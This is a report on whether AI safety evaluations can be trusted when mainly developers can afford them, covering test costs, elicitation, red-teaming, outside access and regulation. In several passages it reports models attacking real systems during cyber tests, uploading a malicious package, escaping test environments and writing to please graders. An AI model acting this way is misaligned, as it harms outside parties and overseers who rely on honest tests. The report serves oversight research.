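# Whether AI Safety Evaluations Can Be Trusted When Only the Developer Can Afford to Run Them

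## What safety evaluations are and what the large ones cost

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, tends to misbehave, or has safeguards that work. A tester might give the model a copy of a company network and see whether it can break in, watch whether it oversteps its instructions during a long coding job, or try to trick it into explaining how to grow a pathogen. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run these tests before they release a model and publish a summary of the results. Outside groups also run tests, including independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years.

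The largest safety evaluations now take thousands of attempts by a model, days of machine time, or both. Few people outside the developers can pay for that, so everyone else often has only the developer's account of what happened.

### How a test result enters a release decision

Several developers have published safety policies that tie their decisions to test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies share. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections. The developers commit to stop deploying or developing a model if it reaches a threshold before those protections are ready. They also say they intend to test in a way that doesn't underestimate the model's abilities, since an underestimate could make a dangerous model appear to be below the threshold.

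OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 is a recent case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out, based on its internal tests, that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

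More tests followed, including some in which experts tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and it now judged them sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later. Outside testers took part, but OpenAI set the threshold, weighed the evidence and decided to release the model.

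### The parts of a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation, in its simplest form, as giving an AI system an input and applying a grading rule to the output. Most of the expensive evaluations test agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. In one of Anthropic's examples, a coding agent must fix a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

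A run is one complete attempt at that task. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is one example. The transcript is a record of the run, including every file the agent opened, every command it issued and sometimes its written reasoning. A transcript can mislead a careless reader. For example, an agent that books flights may end its run by saying the booking succeeded when the airline's database holds no reservation, so a good grader checks the database.

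Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, through prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts. If the coding agent fails to repair the login page in 50 steps, but succeeds once the testers allow 500 steps and add a debugging tool, then the first test missed an ability the model already had.

This is why positive and negative findings need such different amounts of work. A presence result is a finding that a model can or does do something, and one good example can establish it. AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The seven failures don't weaken the conclusion that the model can complete the attack.

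An absence claim is a claim that a model cannot or does not do something. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that neither Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved any challenge in the firm's "Elite" class. That is evidence that the hardest attacks are beyond both models, but its strength depends on how well Irregular drew out the models' abilities. Anthropic warns product teams that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many runs, the cause is usually a broken task, not an incapable agent. Most findings that would reassure the public about a model are absence claims, and the only way to strengthen them is to test more thoroughly, which costs money.

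### Three kinds of test that grow expensive

Large elicitation sweeps run one or more models through many tasks under many setups to find the setup in which each model does best. The cost multiplies with the number of models, scaffolds, tasks and repetitions, and with the token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in each run. (Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word.) Testing two models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks, five times each, takes 3,000 runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $3.26 per task on one coding benchmark. At that rate, this modest sweep would cost about $9,800. But the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32 depending on the model and scaffold, so the same 3,000 runs might cost as little as $240 or as much as $96,000.

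*Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a robotics project that covered 4,025 combinations of task, model and scaffold. The project cost more than $120,000 in model fees and used over 28,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. It was not a safety test, but a thorough search for a model's hidden abilities would be structured in much the same way. Testers could save money by lowering the token budget, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that the budget itself changes how capable a model appears.

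In a long-horizon agent test, a model works alone on one task for hours or days, and the cost depends mainly on the length of each run. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at its simulated network attack. At $15 per million tokens, the 2025 list price for text fed into Claude Opus 4.1, a run of that length would cost $1,500, and ten would cost $15,000, before any discount for text the model rereads. Text the model writes costs more. Some long tests also need their own hardware, because the agent's task is to train other models. Grading adds to the cost as well. In OpenAI's PaperBench test, agents try to reproduce published AI research. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found in *PaperBench* that a human expert can need tens of hours to grade one attempt. They built an automated judge instead, which also costs money to run.

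Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. A small team can do it by hand. On a larger scale, it is an automated search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to help with things its developer has forbidden. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without redesign. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the search took over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The best attack it found initially let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, and 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

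Red-teaming costs grow with the number of attack methods, the attempts per method, and the length of the task over which an attack has to keep working, which in this benchmark ran to hundreds of tool calls. The developer must also search for attacks again whenever it changes the model or the safeguards, as OpenAI did for Astra two months later. There is no obvious point at which to stop searching, because the 0% result covers only one attack and the next might do better.

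### What the public prices are

In April 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on how people evaluate AI and share the results, compared public cost figures in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The table shows some of them. Each price is for one pass through the whole benchmark, and the ranges cover different models and scaffolds.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost in US dollars |
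|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | One agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks | 0.31 to 180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 software bugs | 4 to 1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent on 165 research questions | 7.80 to 2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | about 5,500 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | One agent on 20 papers, code only | about 4,200 |
| PaperBench | One agent on 20 papers, full test | about 9,500 |
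| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | about 40,000 |

Two items make up most of the PaperBench figure, and the rest is hardware. Each attempt to reproduce a paper costs about $400 in fees for OpenAI's o1 model, or $8,000 for 20 papers. The automated judge adds $66 per paper, or $1,320 for all 20.

The $40,000 figure comes from a university-led project. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported 21,730 runs for that sum, in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Ndzomga, who also co-authored the leaderboard paper, reached a total of $46,000 by adding up the costs in the leaderboard's own records after the team had tested more agents. The coalition's article overstates this by calling it an independent reproduction. The two totals agree because they come from the same data.

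The $40,000 covers only one run of each task. A model may succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next under identical conditions, so a single run is weak evidence. Running everything eight times would cost $320,000. PaperBench alone costs $9,500 per run for a single agent, or $76,000 for eight runs.

A more expensive model doesn't always score much better. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna passed 80.7% of 555 office tasks at a cost of $4.77, while Claude Opus 5 passed 82.7% of the same tasks at a cost of $191. A business choosing an agent can use the cheaper model, but a safety tester can't switch models to save money, because the tester has to evaluate a particular model at full strength, usually the newest and most expensive one.

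Newer models also tend to write more. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran two OpenAI models on seven question-and-answer benchmarks. GPT-4o, which answers directly, produced 5.5 million tokens and cost $109 to test. o1, which reasons at length before answering, produced 44 million tokens and cost $2,767.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025), however, estimates that the price of any fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. So a university may be able to afford a test next year that only a rich company can afford now. By then, though, the ability it measures will also be cheap for everyone else, including people who would misuse it. Cottier put the cost of thorough and timely testing at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

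All the prices in the table are for public benchmarks. PaperBench is the closest to a safety test, since Starace and colleagues offer it as a measure of the autonomous abilities that company safety policies track. The leaderboard does not even cover cybersecurity. What developers spend on their own safety tests is mostly unknown. The GPT-5.6 red-teaming figure is a rare exception, but OpenAI gave it in GPU-hours, not dollars. The coalition's article prices an hour on an H100, a faster chip than the A100, at $2.50, and an hour on an A10, a slower one, at $1.50. If the price of an A100 hour falls between the two, the search would have cost from $1.05 million to $1.75 million at rental prices. OpenAI may well pay less for its computing, but this one part of one model's safety testing probably still cost many times as much as the whole leaderboard.

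### How far the bill can shrink

The expense matters much less when a smaller test gives the same answer, as often happens with fixed question sets. Many of the questions in these sets are redundant. A model that gets one algebra problem right will usually get the next one right, so a few well-chosen questions rank models in nearly the same order as the full set. Researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a large suite that Stanford released in 2022, by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in the ranking. Another group reduced a set of 14,000 exam questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

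There is much less to cut from agent tests. They have dozens or hundreds of tasks rather than thousands, and each task is a long, expensive run. The tasks also overlap less. Across the eight agent benchmarks that Ndzomga studied, the average correlation between results on two tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, so success at one task is a weak predictor of success at another. A new scaffold can also change the results.

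Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The reasoning comes from the statistics of exam design. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a task, the task gives *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about the agent's ability. That is 0.25 when *p* is one half, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and under 0.05 for a task that only one agent in twenty solves. The filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks and left the rankings largely intact. This shrinks the test by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3, though the coalition's article gives 2 to 3.5.

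Tests that involve training models can hardly be made smaller. Evaluating one new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes 80 separate training runs of 12 hours each. Because the training is what is being tested, a team that skips part of it is running a narrower test.

These savings all preserve the ranking of models, which can show that model A is a better hacker than model B. But a company with a capability threshold needs to know whether A can break into a hardened system at all. That depends on absolute performance, which the cheaper evaluations estimate poorly. In Ndzomga's data, the predicted order of agents stayed close to the true order under every condition, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. The fit between predicted and real scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the agents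 used a scaffold new to the method. On one web-browsing benchmark, it fell below zero.

The filter also removes tasks that safety testers need. It drops those that almost no agent has solved, because they do little to separate one agent from another. Irregular's Elite challenges would be among the first removed, even though a first success on one of them is what a safety tester is looking for.

Newer methods also save money by stopping early. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping a run partway and predicting its outcome from the completed part and records from other agents. This seems likely to work worst when a new model succeeds in a way no earlier agent did. AISI's *Optimal stopping* looks better suited to safety work. It introduces a free tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where the estimate is still uncertain. This avoids unnecessary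 repeats, though hard and uncertain cases remain expensive.

### What stands in an outsider's way

Money is only one of four obstacles, so an outsider who can afford an evaluation may still be unable to run it. Developers often cover part of the computing bill with API credits, which are prepaid use of their models. Some of the expense is for things other than computing. To build a harder hacking test, a tester may have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

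Access is a separate problem from cost. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, whatever their budget. Testing safeguards may also require access to more than the model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let its outside red-teamers read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, which ordinary customers can't see.

Evaluations also need skilled staff. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. They also had to write their own system for spreading runs across hundreds of machines. Each paper's marking scheme in PaperBench took several weeks to write and required help from one of that paper's authors. Tests of biological or hacking ability need specialists too.

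The last obstacle is time. One agent benchmark can take weeks if the runs go one after another, and Kapoor and colleagues cut this to hours by running them in parallel. Doing so takes both money and access that allows hundreds of runs at once. A tester with capped access and only a few days before release can't complete a large sweep, whatever their budget.

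## The case for relying on the developer's own tests

A developer faces none of these obstacles. It owns the model, controls the computers, employs the people who built both, and sets the release date. Its tests may well be the most thorough anyone can run, and an outsider who repeated them with less money and less access might only get a weaker version of the same answer.

### What only the developer can see and do

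Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often hide the full text from customers. That text can show whether a model recognized a test or considered something its final answer leaves out. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester can't tell whether it is unable to or was trained not to. The developer can remove most of that doubt by making and testing a version without refusal training.

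Anthropic's investigation of four accidents in its cybersecurity tests shows how much a developer can do with this access. In each case the prompt stated that the Claude model had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was mistakenly connected. The models then attacked real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database.

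An outsider with ordinary access could have done almost none of Anthropic's (2026) investigation of Mythos 5. The model had written repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To find out whether that belief explained its behavior, Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, looked through training data going back to the Claude 4 series, and scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents.

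A developer can also retrain the model. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. This suggested that the model was learning to please a grader. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training and changed the training tasks. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks to see what cheating in training leads to. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved nearly as badly. A test of a finished model can reveal bad behavior, but this experiment also gave evidence about its cause.

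### What a mistake costs the developer

The developer has its own reasons to find problems early. A dangerous release could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and ruin its reputation. A California law, SB 53, also allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Even accidents in testing can delay a developer's work. After the incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

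These incentives are real but uneven. The maximum fine is roughly what OpenAI's jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 would have cost at rental prices, so the fine alone would hardly justify the search. The company would bear most of the cost of delaying a release, but if its model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the losses would fall on people with no connection to the company. It therefore has a stronger reason to look for failures that would soon embarrass it than to keep looking for rare disasters.

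### The security argument for narrow access

Anyone with special access to a model is another target for thieves. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two incidents at METR. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets software use a model, and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of free credits from the model's developer. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use huge numbers of tokens and no one was paying for these.

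In May, attackers probed METR's systems more deliberately, possibly hoping to reach the most advanced models. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly left open a route to unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had exploited it. After investigating with its security consultants, METR believes no one accessed sensitive information in either incident.

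The stolen key worked only on public models, which anyone can pay to use. Losing a key to a model without safeguards would have been much more serious. So would losing a large store of raw reasoning, because a rival can train its own model on it, a form of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) listed only one case of misuse involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that case was illicit distillation.

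Outside testing can also harm bystanders, as the PyPI case shows. A similar accident involved Meta's Muse Spark model. According to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), a configuration error by Irregular gave the model internet access during a test, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's systems.

Anthropic responded to its own incidents by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal tests. It has since resumed both. Outside testers now have to follow new rules, which Anthropic says it also follows internally. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and testers must check this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to break out under close supervision, then monitor every run live so they can stop it if it goes out of bounds. These precautions are sensible, but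 they make outside tests more expensive, and the pause shows that a developer can halt such tests whenever it wants.

The developers' security record weakens the security argument. Anthropic regularly used the misconfigured tests before releases and noticed the open connection only when it searched its old transcripts. A much larger gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, when the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview without those filters for about two weeks. A few carefully chosen evaluators add little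 risk by comparison, so the security argument supports requiring strong security from outside testers much more than it supports keeping their number very small.

### What developers publish instead of access

Most outsiders have to rely on two kinds of document, system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and summarizes its test results and safeguards. The card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, covers hacking tests and attempts by staff and outsiders to defeat the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic concluded that breaking those safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. A risk report covers a company's models together and argues for an overall level of risk.

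Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced these reports in February and requires one every three to six months. Anthropic's experts write the draft, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. After they approve it, it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The public version can leave out trade secrets, private information, and material that would be dangerous or unlawful to publish.

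Outside review is mandatory only if two conditions hold at once:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0 defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.
- The report is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls that condition a very high bar. A report meets the second condition if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust judges that it does. When a review does happen, the terms are fairly strong. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly unredacted report, and can publish criticism as long as it reveals nothing confidential.

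By August, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4. Since April the Trust has been able to demand an outside review, whose reviewers it must approve. But since July the company has had to show the complete report to only 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. The rest see a version with minimal redactions. The change matters because Anthropic relies partly on its staff to object if the public version hides too much.

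### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent incidents. The report also disclosed the eleven-month gap in the biological filters. An outsider could hardly have found this gap, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs. Anthropic had a Claude model search every message people sent during the period. Staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that internal use and planned red-teaming could not explain, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also corrected its February rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

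Anthropic found and published an embarrassing failure that no one else was in a position to find, which is probably the best evidence for trusting a developer's account. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by this, but only on the assumption that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst, which readers of the public version can't check. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

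Anthropic did try to check the draft for omissions, but it gave the job to one of its own models. An instance of Mythos 5 received access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and spent 24 minutes checking whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. It began by noting its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It judged the misalignment section candid and largely faithful, but it had three criticisms:

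- One part was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstract version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. It published the report anyway, along with the review.

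The review was useful because it made public a missing incident and a dispute among senior staff over the new risk rating. But it can't replace an outside review. If Mythos 5 were misaligned in a way that made it hide problems, its review would be least reliable on the parts of the report that most needed checking. The Trust could have demanded an outside review but didn't. METR later reviewed the misalignment section.

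### What the developer decides alone

The developer has the access to search thoroughly, but it also decides what to look for. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it found in the four incidents. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the rules and that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real. It added one only after the incidents showed that it was needed.

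A developer can also change the threshold a result has to meet. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups make new biological or chemical weapons. In May, Anthropic narrowed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, Anthropic says its models may give relevant groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat that worries it. That may be right, but the same evidence could plausibly have met the old threshold, and no outsider had to agree to the change.

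The decision to stop searching matters just as much. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and on July 30 reported three incidents, which it described as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, later sent a letter listing questions the company had not fully answered, including whether there were only three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. After its longer investigation, it also withdrew its first explanation and concluded that the models' behavior was misaligned. If the company had stopped in July, the public would still have the wrong count and the milder explanation.

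Written commitments do little to limit this discretion. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest on letting third parties replicate evaluations of dangerous abilities, with 50%, and OpenAI was next with 25%. These scores give partial credit for what a framework promises and don't measure the share of tests that outsiders can repeat. Both companies could still choose whether to involve outsiders at all. All 12 companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

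The scores cover only what companies promise, and a company may allow more than that in practice. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which lets a formal outside reviewer publish criticism freely, except for confidential details. That provision would probably earn some credit on the last criterion, but only for reviews that take place.

### Whether staff can talk to outside evaluators

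Outsiders who can't repeat a test can still learn a lot from the people who ran it, depending on how freely those people can talk. In its scaling policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It also promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report possible breaches of the policy. Neither promise covers sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator.

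A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, as METR's security incidents show. But employees who don't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn which questions to ask. Clear permission in advance would help. For the investigation of its four incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to employees and lets those employees share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and covers only that investigation.

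## The case for paying outsiders to run the tests again

Even an employee who can speak freely can describe only the tests the company chose to run. On a stricter view, a safety result counts only once someone with no stake in it has obtained it, so society should pay for independent reruns, in which an outside body repeats the developer's test or runs an equivalent one.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) names conflicts of interest as a key problem when companies assess their own models. Such a conflict can affect ordinary choices about what to report, even if nobody lies. Suppose a model completes an attack in 30% of attempts, as Mythos Preview did in AISI's 32-step simulation. Three attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). A developer that makes three attempts with each of four equally good scaffolds has an 81% chance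 of seeing no successes with at least one of them. It could then persuade itself that this scaffold gave the cleanest test. An outsider with no stake in the result would have no reason to prefer that scaffold.

### The Zero Energy result

The best recent example of an outside test is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1. Zero Energy is the hardest cyber range AISI has built, a simulated network for a model to attack. It represents the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. AISI planted a weak route in earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so a model has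 to find a way through that the builders did not intend.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model took over the network without human help in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

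Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it didn't give them login details. The result therefore shows that these models can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, but not that they could gain the foothold or escape detection. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests for attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

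AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Irregular, another outside tester, had earlier tested GPT-6 Astra and seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two tests used different targets, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who had read only Irregular's assessment would have thought the model less dangerous, which is a reason to pay for more than one outside test.

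However, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, four days after AISI stopped testing, and the public had to wait another two weeks for AISI's report.

### How far the $168 figure generalizes

If the average run cost about as much as the median, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000 and the 11 runs of GPT-6 Astra about $4,700. The total of about $6,700 is less than the cost of one pass through PaperBench, and many universities could afford it. Some decisive tests are cheap to run once someone has built them and the developer has granted access.

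People have also overestimated what such runs cost. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* discusses a public estimate of $12,500 for a single 100-million-token attempt by Mythos Preview on a simulated network. That estimate priced every token at the rate for text the model writes, so it was an upper limit. AISI later put the cost of a 100-million-token run with a Claude Opus 4 model at roughly $85. Mythos Preview is more expensive, but much of the gap probably comes from the discount for text that agents reread at every step.

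However, the $168 is the cost of a success, and nobody can say how much it would cost to show that GPT-5.6 Sol can't solve the range. Sol failed every attempt, but AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The figure also leaves out the cost of building the test. AISI hasn't said how many people worked on Zero Energy, but five specialists on $150,000 a year would cost about $310,000 over five months, the same as 1,860 runs at the median price. AISI expected the range to stay difficult for much longer than it did. Two models have now solved it every time, so it can't measure how much better the next model is, and someone has to pay for a harder range. The cost of building ranges is a decent argument for public money, because AISI can use the same range on every company's models, and intends to. If four companies each built their own, they would pay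 for the work four times, and no one could compare the results.

Some tests would be expensive to build even with public money. To make a harder hacking test, EquiStamp would have to buy unpublished software flaws, and its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One developer dismissed this concern and said its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save money, but it would mean running the test on other people's systems.

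Zero Energy was also easy to score, because the model either takes over the network or doesn't. Tests are probably cheap only when one clear success would settle the question and a computer can recognize that success. Most tests meant to reassure people don't meet those conditions.

### How limited access produces false reassurance

AISI had unusually good access. Its twelve runs of 15.4 hours total about 185 hours, so to fit them into four days, or 96 hours, it must have run several at once. Many outside testers can't do that. In July 2026, some told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. Larger tests were also driving up their computing bills.

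These limits bias the results toward underestimating what a model can do. If a model succeeds at a task in 30% of attempts, an evaluator who can afford ten attempts will miss the ability about 3% of the time, while one whose quota runs out after two will miss it 49% of the time and may then report that the model failed.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time.

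With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its responses. If AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way with its public safeguards on, refusals might have hidden much of what it can do. Grey-box access also lets evaluators see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. If a model would give a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who collects 100 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but the token probabilities may reveal it. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the system and lets them train the model further, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

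Outside testers need information about the training data, the developer's own results, how it deploys the model and the details of its safeguards. Without this information, they may miss the same problems the developer missed. If the developer tested a specially trained version and doesn't say so, an outsider who tests the standard version may get a lower score and wrongly conclude that the developer exaggerated the danger.

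Evaluators need time to find and repair broken tasks, which can make a capable model look incapable. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators got anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels and match each to a phrase in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

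| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

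Giving outsiders deeper access increases the risk that they leak the developer's secrets, and it takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems with methods other industries already use, such as supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and a staff member who handles evaluators' requests. They also concede that a malicious evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, which is a good reason to vet evaluators before giving them access to such a model.

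Even a well-equipped outsider may start testing too late. Shortly before the Axios article, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that outsiders should already be testing a model during training and internal tests, because a misaligned model can do harm at those stages. Starting earlier would also give outsiders more time, but the models would be unfinished, and someone would have to repeat the tests on the final version.

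### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to securing access. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls on them to give outside evaluators adequate resources, which could include computing, and "appropriate" access to their models, information and time. But it doesn't say what "appropriate" means. If Charnock and colleagues have matched the levels correctly, a company could meet the lowest standard by letting evaluators send prompts and telling them very little. The AI Act itself is firmer, because it lets the European Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These powers took effect in August 2026, but a university or nonprofit can't invoke them on its own.

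California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing that. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that might one day help outsiders pay for large tests but isn't available yet. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach. It requires developers to publish their safety framework and report serious incidents, but it doesn't give evaluators the right to test models.

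In the United States, testing before release still depended on developers' goodwill when Axios reported on it in July. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Chan thought the short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all resulted from this.

### Who could pay, and what each source does to independence

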